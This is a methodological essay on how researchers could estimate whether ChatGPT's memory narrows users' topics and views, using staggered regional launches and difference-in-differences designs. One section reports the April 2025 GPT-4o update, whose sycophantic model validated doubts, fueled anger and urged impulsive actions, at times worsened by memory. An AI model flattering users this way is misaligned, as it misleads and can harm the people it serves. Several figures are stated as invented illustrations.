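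Qiu and colleagues, who also studied how the diversity of users' messages changed after model updates, describe in mathematical terms how a shared model could make a whole population more certain and less accurate. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it has partly learned its opinion from them, so they count their own views twice. If

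(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the errors feed on themselves and nobody's estimate settles on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Switching off one person's memory would not protect her, because she would still hear the AI's opinion. But nobody knows the real weights, and Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also mention fact-checking as a force in the other direction.

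Training a shared model on conversations shaped by memory doesn't necessarily make its answers less varied. Even if each user asks about a narrower range of things, the pooled conversations can stay varied because users differ from one another.

To find out, a company would have to train separate models for the memory group and the holdout group, each on its own group's conversations. Brennan and colleagues warn that models trained on less data perform worse, and that if one group is much smaller, its model is affected more. If the holdout were 1% of users, its model would be trained on 1% of the conversations. One solution is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training each model on the pooled data, with more weight on the data that its own group was likely to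 produce. That wastes less data, but the company still has to train two models.

Shared data can even make the worse of two systems look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for simple algorithms that repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. A "greedy" algorithm always picks whatever has done best so far, so on its own it can get stuck on a mediocre option. If it shares data with an algorithm that tries more options, it learns about the better ones without losing payoffs to experiments, and can then outperform the algorithm that ran them.

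An assistant that keeps returning to a known interest resembles the greedy algorithm. If it learns from users without memory which other suggestions people enjoy, it may seem less narrowing in a trial than it would be if everyone had memory. Li, Wang and Wang suggest increasing the share of users on the apparently better system and checking whether the average result for all users gets worse. Companies could adapt this check to memory, but the average would also change with the seasons and with each new model, so a clear answer might take several rounds.

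A smaller experiment could test the training effect alone. Researchers could train several copies of a small model on the memory group's conversations and several on an equal number from the other group, then ask every copy the same open-ended questions with memory off. If the memory group's copies gave less varied answers, s would probably be more than zero for that kind of model. Researchers would need several copies per group because two models can differ by chance even when trained on data from the same source.

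## Which users got memory first, and what else changed at the time?

Researchers who compare whole countries avoid most spillovers between colleagues and housemates, who nearly always live in the same country. OpenAI has in effect set up such comparisons several times by launching ChatGPT's memory in some countries and on some plans before others. But it didn't pick the countries at random, and it changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks. Anyone who treats these launches as an experiment needs to know who got which kind of memory, when they got it, and what else changed at the same time.

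### The launches

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and its original 2024 announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, to which it later added dated updates. Researchers need both because the release notes have no entry for the launches of September 2024 and April 2025. Plus, Pro and the cheaper Go are paid plans for individuals, while Team, Enterprise and Edu are for organizations. In the rows for 2025, "Europe" means the countries that The Decoder lists as excluded that April: the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI's 2024 entry says only "Europe".

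| Date | Who got it | Type of memory | Default setting | Who remained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | A small share of Free and Plus users | Saved memories | Apparently on | Everyone else |
| 29 April 2024 | Plus users outside Europe and South Korea | Saved memories | Apparently on | Europe and South Korea; most Free users; Team and Enterprise |
| 5 September 2024 | Free, Team and Enterprise users | Saved memories | Apparently on | Europeans and Koreans still waiting their turn |
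| Around 5 September 2024 | Europe and South Korea | Saved memories | Off, at least in the Mac app | No large group |
| 10 April 2025 | Plus and Pro users outside Europe | Chat-history memory | On for people who had memory on | Europe; Free users everywhere; Team, Enterprise and Edu for some weeks |
| 8 May 2025 | Plus and Pro users in Europe | Chat-history memory | Off | Free users everywhere |
| 3 June 2025 | Free users | A lighter chat-history memory | On outside Europe for people who had memory on; a prompt in Europe | Europeans who did not accept the prompt |
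| 4 June 2026 | Plus and Pro users in the United States | One continually updated summary | Apparently on, with a way back to the old list | Paying users elsewhere; Free and Go users, for some weeks |

"Apparently on" is an inference. OpenAI's announcements explain how to turn memory off, which suggests that most people started with it on.

### How long each gap lasted

The test group of February 2024 may be the most valuable in the table. For about eleven weeks, a few Free and Plus users had access to saved memories while others on the same plans in the same countries did not. OpenAI said it wanted to learn how useful the feature was, but it did not explain how it chose the testers. If it chose them at random, it has already run a short memory holdout, and it could still measure narrowing in that group if it kept the logs. Outsiders can't measure this because they don't know who was in the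 test.

The longest regional gap with known dates lasted about four months. It began on 29 April 2024, when paying users in most of the world got saved memories but those in Europe and South Korea did not. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new AI features, posted on 5 September that the European and Korean launch was under way, and later reported that it had taken about two weeks to reach everyone. The end of the gap is uncertain by a week or two in either direction, which matters little for a four-month comparison. Free users elsewhere got saved memories at almost the same time as paying users in Europe, so they can't be a comparison group for the European launch.

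In Europe and South Korea, people also had to find the feature and switch it on. Neowin's *ChatGPT starts rolling out a crucial macOS app update in Europe* and iMore's *ChatGPT on Mac just got a big update in the EU* both report that memory was off by default in the Mac app. If the website and phone apps worked the same way, the share of Europeans with memory probably rose gradually over months instead of jumping in September.

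The 2025 gap was much shorter. Paying users in Europe waited 28 days for chat-history memory, from 10 April to 8 May. LatestLY reproduces a 9 May post from OpenAI announcing that the European launch was complete. OpenAI left the feature off by default there, whereas paying users elsewhere had received it automatically if they had memory on. From 9 May, paying Europeans had the same access as paying users elsewhere, but a researcher who counted them all as using the feature from that day would include many who had never switched it on.

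South Korea had waited with Europe in 2024, but The Decoder's list of excluded countries for April 2025 doesn't include it, so Korean subscribers apparently got chat-history memory at the same time as Americans. This makes Korean users especially useful for testing whether memory affected people's interests. If memory made European users' interests follow a different course from Americans' in both years, Koreans might have resembled Europeans in 2024 and Americans in 2025. They should not have switched like this if the cause was something particular to Europe, such as its long summer holidays.

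Free users had no chat-history memory in any country until 3 June 2025, nearly eight weeks after the first paying users got it. They form a second comparison group within each country, although people who pay for an assistant probably use it more and for different things. Organizations on the Team, Enterprise and Edu plans also had to wait, but OpenAI promised them the feature only "in a few weeks", which is too vague to establish when that comparison ends.

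The 2026 launch has the same problem. OpenAI began with paying users in the United States on 4 June and planned to reach other countries and the Free and Go plans over the following weeks. The launch was still in progress on 12 June, and the release notes don't record when it reached any other country. OpenAI promised to notify each user inside ChatGPT when the new system became available to them. Before a similar launch in the future, researchers could recruit a panel and ask people to report the day the notice appeared.

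Some people in these comparison groups may have had memory in another assistant. According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini could draw on earlier chats from mid-February 2025, two months before ChatGPT could. European subscribers who lacked the feature in ChatGPT that April might have been using it in Gemini, if Google offered it in their country. Google had also released Saved Info, a list of stored facts, shortly before 5 September 2024. According to TestingCatalog, it worked just like ChatGPT's saved memories, but Google soon withdrew it. A withdrawal could be as useful to researchers as a launch, because it would show whether narrowing reverses, but this one probably came too early for much narrowing to have occurred.

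### Two years of chats at once

Everyone who got saved memories in 2024 started with an empty list, because ChatGPT did not fill it from older chats. Any narrowing should therefore have built up gradually as memories were added.

The April 2025 version of ChatGPT's memory could draw on all of a person's past conversations. Someone who had discussed his restaurant with ChatGPT every week since 2023 suddenly had an assistant with two years of material about it, while someone who had joined in March had one with a few weeks of material. If memory narrows what people ask, the restaurant owner's range of questions might have shrunk within days, but the newcomer's would have changed slowly or not at all.

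A change in April that was just as large among newcomers as among people with years of chats would therefore be hard to attribute to memory. A larger change among long-time users would be less convincing evidence that memory was the cause, because they differ from newcomers in other ways and may respond more strongly to any change in the product. The range of what they ask may also already be narrower, leaving less room for it to shrink, which would hide an effect.

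People who had already opted out of memory did not get the upgrade at launch. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT showed users a notification at startup telling them whether memory was on, so some people learned about the feature on the day it became more powerful. Like the nudges in an encouragement design, the notification itself could have changed what they asked. The testers of early 2024 probably saw fewer reminders, since OpenAI added a notice for each updated memory in response to feedback from that test.

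Free users received a more limited version of memory in June 2025. It recalled only recent chats, to provide what OpenAI calls "short term continuity", whereas the subscriber version developed a longer-term understanding of the user. Free users also had to be logged in and, on a phone, have a recent version of the app. A year later, OpenAI wrote that it had only just become able to offer Free users a version of its background memory process that met its quality standard, after cutting the computing power needed about fivefold. The 2025 free version was probably much weaker than the paid one, so a finding that it didn't narrow what Free users asked or thought that summer would be poor evidence about subscribers.

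Users' exposure to memory also changed between launches. From September 2025, Pro users with both kinds of memory turned on could get Pulse, a daily set of updates that ChatGPT researched overnight based on their memory and past chats. Pulse raised subjects before the user had asked about anything, as a feed does, so it might narrow people more than memory that only affects answers. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would end Pulse. In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced "fast answers" to common factual questions, and these don't use memory. A user with memory on throughout 2026 might therefore still have received many answers that it did not affect.

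### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

European users had been waiting two weeks for chat-history memory when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI described it in the release notes as better at deciding when to save memories, more proactive, and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Users found it sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

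| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Paying users outside Europe get chat-history memory |
| 16 April | ChatGPT starts using memories to word its web searches |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update |
| 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the earlier version |
| 8 May | Paying users in Europe get chat-history memory |

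The release notes list no regional limit on the update, so it presumably reached people both with and without chat-history memory. If it affected both groups equally, it would not change the difference between them. But memory may have made the flattery worse. OpenAI reports that this happened in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. This is consistent with tests by researchers at MIT and Penn State, in which a memory profile made only some models more agreeable.

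An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers measure topic entropy day by day, and for five days the faulty model widens the gap between people with and without chat-history memory by 0.14 bits. Averaged over the 28 days of Europe's wait, that adds

0.14 × 5/28 = 0.025 bits

to the apparent effect. If memory otherwise narrowed people by 0.05 bits, the estimate would be half as large again. The extra 0.025 bits would be a real effect of memory, but only of memory combined with a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

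Researchers could leave out the days from 24 to 29 April. That would not remove all of the model's effects, because the conversations people had with it remained after OpenAI withdrew it, and chat-history memory can draw on them later. If a user was told that weekend that his plan to quit his job was brilliant, the subject might keep coming up in May. A flattering model is also more likely to affect how people judge their own views than how many subjects they ask about, so this is a bigger problem for studies of viewpoints than for studies of topics.

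Memory changed again during the wait when, on 16 April, ChatGPT began using memories to word its searches. A note about a user could then influence which web pages the model read as well as how it answered. A study of the April launch that excludes later changes to memory can therefore cover only six days, from 10 to 15 April.

The episode is also a warning for companies that want to test memory on their own users. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare them with the rest. It checked ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use, and the results looked favorable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. A company could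 make the same mistake with a memory holdout if it measured only satisfaction and use, since people might enjoy an assistant that keeps returning to their favorite subject.

Researchers can't rely on the release notes for a full list of such changes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It did not announce the April update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle, and it acknowledged that the release notes lacked enough detail about what had changed.

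### Other features that arrived in some places first

Changes that reach everyone at once are manageable because they affect both sides of a comparison. OpenAI launched the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 and retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT at the end of that month. There is no obvious reason why Europeans would have reacted very differently from Americans.

Features that reach only some countries are a more serious problem, and memory is not the only feature that has often reached Europe late. In December 2024, OpenAI left out the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein when it added video and screen sharing to voice chats. On 8 May 2025, the day European subscribers got chat-history memory, OpenAI began letting subscribers connect deep research, a tool that writes long reports with citations, to their files on the programming site GitHub. It excluded individual subscribers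 in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK for a week. Connections to OneDrive, SharePoint and Dropbox followed that month with the same exclusion. In August, OpenAI's connections to outside apps were still generally unavailable to Plus and Pro users in these countries.

These connections could easily affect the range of questions people ask. A subscriber in Chicago who links her work files may start asking mostly about work, while a subscriber in Berlin who can't link his may keep asking about more varied subjects. Comparing the two would make memory seem to narrow people's questions more than it does. The bias could also go the other way if linked files give people new subjects to ask about.

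Comparing users on different plans within a country avoids regional differences, but the plans differed in more than memory. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, two weeks after Plus users got saved memories, and gave Plus users a message limit up to five times higher than Free users had. A higher limit lets people ask about more subjects. It also produces larger samples of prompts, which inflate measured entropy.

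The 2026 memory launch in the United States coincided with new features for money and jobs. On 15 May, OpenAI began letting American Pro users connect their bank accounts and ask about their spending. It added live job listings for Americans on individual plans on 1 June, three days before the new memory system, and extended the finance feature to American Plus users on 26 June. If Americans asked more about money and jobs that summer than Canadians did, these features could be the cause rather than memory. Researchers could exclude questions about money and jobs in both countries and see whether a difference remains, but this would also exclude any narrowing towards those subjects that memory did cause.

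## What could a comparison of early and late regions recover?

When a change reaches everyone on the same day, researchers have no comparison group and can only look for a break in the trend on that day. Qiu and colleagues looked for such breaks in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, on the dates when the site that gathered the conversations switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Their study is about model updates, not memory, but it shows what researchers can learn without a comparison group.

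The data cover 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people over a year, with a four-month gap for GPT-4. People used a copy of ChatGPT that sent their prompts to OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software use the models. ChatGPT's memory is part of OpenAI's own app, and Qiu and colleagues don't mention memory in the copy when they describe the data. The breaks they found were therefore probably unrelated to stored notes.

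The method, a regression kink design, fits one curve to the diversity of people's messages before a switch and another to their diversity afterwards, then tests whether the slope changes on the day of the switch. For example, diversity might fall by 0.01 per month before the switch and by 0.03 per month afterwards. Most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually and shouldn't cause a sudden change in slope on that day.

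On the main measure, the lineage diversity of moral, political and religious concepts, the slope turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. But at the last GPT-3.5 switch, three other measures showed weak or no evidence of a decline or downward turn (p = 0.15, 0.41 and 0.63), and topic entropy seemed to turn upwards (p = 0.06). Over the whole year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

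New versions may also attract new users. To allow for this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who they were, the date, the language and other factors. After updates, diversity was lower on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two. It was not significant on the main measure (p = 0.07, 181 users).

Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. Anything else that happened around the same date could have changed the trend. A better model might also lead people to bring it more of the same kind of work, such as programming, without any feedback loop. A group that kept the old version would have helped rule out events that affected everyone as the cause.

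### Subtracting the change in the late regions

When a memory launch reaches some regions before others, difference-in-differences uses the later regions as a comparison group. Researchers could measure average topic entropy in both groups in the month before the early launch and the month after it, then compare the changes.

| | Before (bits) | After (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early regions, which get memory | 3.00 | 2.90 | −0.10 |
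| Late regions, which are still waiting | 3.10 | 3.06 | −0.04 |

The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

(2.90 − 3.00) − (3.06 − 3.10) = −0.06 bits

Comparing the regions only after the launch would give −0.16, which includes the 0.10 gap that already existed. Looking only at the early regions would give −0.10, which includes a decline that also occurred in the late regions, where nobody had the new feature.

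With more regions and months, researchers usually estimate the same thing with a regression:

Y_rt = α_r + λ_t + βD_rt + ε_rt

Y_rt is the average entropy in region r in month t. α_r captures lasting differences between regions, λ_t captures changes shared by all regions in a given month, and ε_rt is the remaining noise. D_rt is 1 if the region has memory that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect. Like the assignment effect in a holdout, β is averaged over everyone, including people who switched memory off.

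The estimate is right only if entropy in the early regions would also have fallen by 0.04 bits without memory, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call it "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe how the early regions would have changed after the launch without memory. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the launch. If both had fallen by 0.03 bits in the previous month, the assumption would look plausible. If the early regions had fallen by 0.05 and the late ones by 0.03, up to a third of the −0.06 might come from a difference in trend that existed before the launch.

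The trends may be parallel only among similar people. For example, heavy users might narrow faster everywhere, and the early regions might have more of them. Callaway and Sant'Anna address this by giving more weight to people in the comparison group who resemble those in the early group, which here means heavy users in the late regions.

The comparison also assumes that people don't react to memory before they get it. Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* that this applies to late adopters too if researchers use them for comparison. If Europeans read in April that ChatGPT would soon remember everything and stopped asking it about their health, their prompts would narrow before memory arrived. The comparison would then understate any narrowing in the early regions.

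### An AI writing tool that reached Australia late

The closest precedent is the study by Corpus and colleagues of Change.org's AI writing tool, which reached Australia eleven weeks late. They compared Australian petitions with those from the United States, Great Britain and Canada, where writers had full access from 2 October 2023. Similarity between petitions rose by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), an increase of 23%.

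This comparison was cleaner than any comparison of ChatGPT's memory launches is likely to be, because Change.org staff confirmed the launch dates and the company kept the same model and instructions behind the tool for all eleven weeks. The researchers also left out April to September 2023, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. A study of ChatGPT's saved memories should likewise leave out the weeks in early 2024 when OpenAI was testing them on a small group.

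The researchers chose Australia as the comparison country because its earlier trends matched those of the early countries closely enough. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their trends were too different. As a further check, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of late countries that tracks the early countries before the launch, and got consistent results.

Even with Australia, the earlier trends in the number of people writing petitions weren't parallel, so the researchers used a forecasting model for that outcome. In a memory study, the earlier trends might be parallel for topic entropy but not for the range of viewpoints, so researchers would have to check each outcome separately.

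The effect on similarity was about 0.05 in each of the eleven weeks, so it seems to have appeared immediately and stayed steady. That makes sense for a tool that writes the text itself. The researchers estimate that it generated over half of the petitions written with access to it. Memory has to act through people's own choices about what to ask next, so its effect would probably be slower and smaller.

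The study also measured how much different people's petitions resembled one another. It could hardly have measured the range of each person's interests, because only 6.4% of users wrote more than one petition. These repeat writers helped rule out that the tool had simply attracted different people. Their second petitions were 39% longer than their first if they gained access to the tool in between, but only 6–7% longer if they had access both times or neither time. A study of ChatGPT could make this kind of comparison for a much larger share of users.

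### Trends that had already diverged

Some groups' trends differ for years without anyone noticing. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared several kinds of Reddit community with 90 hobby communities before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). This fall alone doesn't show that people had started asking ChatGPT instead, because the communities' trends may already have differed before the release.

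Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. On their logarithmic scale, the average result at these placebo dates was −0.197, compared with −0.202 at the real launch. The curiosity communities had been shrinking by about 18% a year all along. A very low p-value therefore couldn't show that the launch caused the decline, because it only ruled out chance.

Researchers could also pretend that the launch had happened on earlier dates and estimate its "effect" then. They would have to avoid the months in 2024 when Europe and South Korea were waiting for saved memories, because a pretend launch then would pick up a real difference in memory. If saved memories slowly narrow what people ask and think, that narrowing might also have been faster in the early regions in early 2025, because people there had had saved memories for longer. The trends before the April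 2025 launch would then differ partly because of memory itself.

Seasons can also make trends unequal. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same calendar months in successive years because some communities are always busier at certain times. That wouldn't fully correct for seasons in a study of ChatGPT in April 2025, because Easter fell on 20 April in 2025, while Europeans were waiting for chat-history memory, but on 31 March in 2024. Europeans with a long weekend may ask more about travel and cooking and less about work, whether or not their assistant has memory.

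Researchers can report how far the trends would have to diverge to change their conclusion. Suppose the two groups' changes never differed by more than 0.02 bits at the placebo dates. If the same limit held after the real launch, an estimate of −0.06 bits would mean a true effect between −0.08 and −0.04. If the trends could diverge by three times as much, the range would run from −0.12 to 0, so memory might have had no effect.

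### What April 2025 could show

While paying users in Europe were waiting for chat-history memory in April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A change that reaches every region can cancel out, but only under a condition that is easy to see in symbols. Let g be the change in entropy that would have happened anyway, m the effect of memory, u₁ the effect of the model update on people with memory and u₀ its effect on people without it. Then

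(g + m + u₁) − (g + u₀) = m + (u₁ − u₀)

The general change g cancels out if trends are parallel. The update's effect cancels out only if it was the same for people with and without memory, but OpenAI reported that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

Users on the Free plan can help account for other changes that affected one region more than the other. None of them had chat-history memory until June in either region, so any regional difference among them before then must have another cause. All the figures here are invented, and those for paying users come from the earlier example.

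| | Change in early regions (bits) | Change in late regions (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Free users | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

Subtracting the Free users' difference from the paying users' difference gives

−0.06 − (−0.03) = −0.03 bits

Half of the original estimate therefore came from something other than memory, perhaps the holiday. Economists call this method a triple difference. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) explain in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* that it suits cases where people must meet two conditions to get a treatment. Here, they had to live in an early region and have a paid plan.

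The trends in the two regions no longer have to be parallel, but they must differ by the same amount among Free users as among paying users (*Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption*, 2023). This could fail at Easter if Europeans who pay for ChatGPT use it mainly for work, because a long weekend might then change their questions far more than those of Free users.

The triple difference removes any difference between the two plans that is the same in every region. For example, the effect of Plus users' higher message limits cancels out if it was the same in early and late regions.

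Researchers should classify people by the plan they had the day before the launch. If a woman in Chicago subscribes on 20 April because she wants memory, counting her as a Free user until then and a paying user afterwards would change the makeup of both groups. Researchers also need to be careful when adjusting for age or use. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that adjusting the two regional comparisons separately and then subtracting one from the other can give a badly biased answer, because the two adjustments refer to different populations. They instead use three comparisons, each adjusted to resemble the people who received the treatment.

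Adding the third difference also makes the estimate noisier, since it combines four changes instead of two. If the groups are the same size, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, so a study needs twice as many people in each group to be as precise.

### Four weeks for a slow effect

The 2025 comparison lasted only 28 days. If memory lowers entropy by 0.01 bits a month, the average effect over those four weeks would be about 0.005 bits. Suppose entropy has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits and each person's scores before and after the launch have a correlation of 0.7. Individual changes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.62 bits, and researchers would need about 240,000 people per region to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. OpenAI has that many users, but an unnoticed difference of 0.02 bits between the regions' trends would be four times as large as the effect.

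The window is better suited to finding a sudden change, which is most plausible among people with years of old chats. Researchers could estimate the effect for each week and check whether a gap opened immediately after 10 April. No gap would make a large, rapid effect less likely, but researchers would still know little about what happens over a year.

The 2024 launch is better suited to detecting a slow effect. If memory lowered entropy by 0.01 bits a month in the early regions during the four months when Europe and South Korea were waiting, the gap between early and late regions would reach about 0.04 bits. However, the effect might have taken time to begin, because the lists of saved memories started empty.

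### Comparing with people who already have memory

Including the months after Europe got memory makes the record longer, but the ordinary regression can then give a misleading answer if memory's effect grows over time. Suppose that memory lowers entropy by 0.02 bits in a person's first month with it and by 0.10 bits in the second, and that nothing else changes. The early region gets memory in month 2 and the late region in month 3.

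| | Month 1 (bits) | Month 2 (bits) | Month 3 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Late region | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

Between months 1 and 2, entropy falls by 0.02 bits in the early region and stays the same in the late one. The estimate of −0.02 is correct. Between months 2 and 3, only the late region's access to memory changes, so the regression treats the early region as the comparison group:

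(2.98 − 3.00) − (2.90 − 2.98) = +0.06

The early region already has memory and is still narrowing because of it, so memory appears to have broadened the late region. The regression averages the two results and estimates an effect of +0.02 bits, although memory narrowed everyone who had it. Karim and colleagues call the second calculation a "forbidden comparison". The regression is called a two-way fixed effects regression because it has one set of terms for regions and another for months.

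Callaway and Sant'Anna's method avoids such comparisons. It estimates a separate effect for each group of regions that got memory at the same time and for each month after that. If g is the month when a group got memory and t is a later month or the same one, the effect is

ATT(g, t) = (average change from month g − 1 to month t in that group) − (average change over the same months in regions without memory)

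ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. In the example, the method gives the correct −0.02 bits for month 2. It can't produce an estimate for month 3, because by then every region has memory.

If a third region had never received memory and had stayed at 3.00 bits, the method could estimate all the effects. They would be −0.02 and −0.10 for the early region and −0.02 for the late one, for an average of −0.047. The ordinary regression would still give −0.02 with the third region included, because in this case it gives no weight to the largest effect.

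Once Europe got chat-history memory, no region was left where paying ChatGPT users lacked it, so comparing early and late regions can estimate its effect only for the four weeks before then. Free users could extend the comparison until 3 June, when they got a lighter version, but only if the questions of Free and paying users would have followed parallel trends without the feature.

Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to minimum wages in US states between 2001 and 2007. A two-way fixed effects regression that allowed trends to differ by region showed no harm to teenage employment, while their own estimates suggested that higher minimum wages reduced it. But they also found evidence that employment trends had not been parallel before the increases. They advise caution about the result, since their method still relies on parallel trends.

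The difference between methods is often small in practice. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) cites a large re-analysis of political science studies in which newer estimators rarely overturned the original conclusions and typically had much more uncertainty. The two-way fixed effects regression works well when an effect is the same over time and across regions. That seems a poor assumption for memory, since the assistant stores more about people every month.

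Some evidence also suggests that the effects of AI tools change with time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. It used another estimator built for staggered adoption and reported a short-term gain in speed and a long-term increase in code complexity. Unlike ChatGPT users, who did not choose when their region got memory, these projects chose when to adopt Cursor.

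### Millions of users in a handful of regions

A company could measure average entropy in each region almost exactly, because it has millions of users. It would still have few regions, and each one has its own holidays, news and school exams. Suppose events like these typically move a region's average by 0.03 bits from one month to the next, independently of other regions. The difference between two regions' changes would then have a standard deviation of

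0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042 bits

An estimate of −0.06 would be only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, even with a billion users. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains more generally that the usual confidence intervals can be unreliable when there are few independent groups, however many people each group contains.

Karim and colleagues took earnings data for American women from 1979 to 1999 and pretended that randomly chosen states had passed a law. Since no such law existed, a test at the 5% level should have given a significant result in about 5% of runs. With one state adopting early and one adopting late, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with its standard margins of error gave one in 30–40% of runs, even with up to 30 other states for comparison.

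The cluster jackknife reduced the false alarms to between 9% and 16%. It leaves out each state in turn, recalculates the effect and uses the spread of the results to set the margin of error. With three early and three late states, false alarms fell to about 5–7%. The technique can't help if researchers treat Europe as a single region, because removing Europe would leave nothing to compare with.

Treating each country as a separate region probably doesn't solve the problem. In April 2025, 32 European countries were waiting for chat-history memory, but most of them share the Easter holidays and many share the same news, so their averages probably move together. For an event that affects all of Europe, 32 countries provide little more information than one.

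The Change.org study had only four countries in its main comparison. Corpus and colleagues calculated their margins of error by grouping the data into 18 monthly groups. This accounts for events that affect all four countries within a month, but not for something that made Australian petitions unusual for the whole eleven weeks. They also checked the results by grouping the data by country, although four groups are few for that method. The consistent results with New Zealand and India are more reassuring.

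*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* describes an early method by Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang for small numbers of groups. Its threshold for significance is stricter than the standard one and depends on the number of groups minus two. With four countries, an estimate would have to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with the usual 1.96. With two regions, subtracting two leaves zero, so the method can't test anything.

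Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, review other methods for studies in which only one or a few groups receive a treatment. For ChatGPT, researchers could also use the placebo dates. If the estimate for April 2025 were much larger than any false effect found on earlier dates, a regional coincidence would be a less likely explanation. Ibrahim and Zaki caution that results from neighbouring dates are not independent, because they share most of their months.

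### Logs and donated histories

Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are best placed to get stronger evidence, because they can randomize and they have longer records of each user. To study the 2025 launch, OpenAI would need each person's prompts from well before and after 10 April, along with their country and plan on 9 April. Daily records of memory settings and model versions would also help. If the company also recorded which answers drew on past chats, it could check whether any narrowing was greatest among people whose answers memory had affected most.

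Outside researchers could ask people to donate their ChatGPT histories. A history downloaded in 2026 may still include conversations from 2024, so the researchers could assemble a baseline even after the launch. They would have to ask donors where they lived and which plan they had in April 2025. Donors wouldn't need to remember when they switched memory on, because the basic comparison depends only on when it became available to them.

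With a standard deviation of 0.62 bits for individual changes, detecting an effect of 0.06 bits would take about 1,700 paying donors from early regions and 1,700 from late ones. A triple difference would take about 3,400 in each of four groups, or more than 13,000 people in total. Each person would need enough prompts both before and after the launch to give a reliable score. These estimates don't account for events that affect a whole region.

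The donors would also be unrepresentative. People who gave up ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 might no longer have their histories, and people who worry about privacy would be less likely to share them. Deleted conversations could distort the results too. If people deleted chats at the same rate in both periods and both regions, the comparison would remove much of this distortion. But chat-history memory gave people in the early regions a new reason to delete old conversations, because the assistant could now bring them up.

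Researchers would also have to recruit people in both early and late regions. The donated histories in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* come from four countries that were all in the early group for both launches, so none come from people in late regions.
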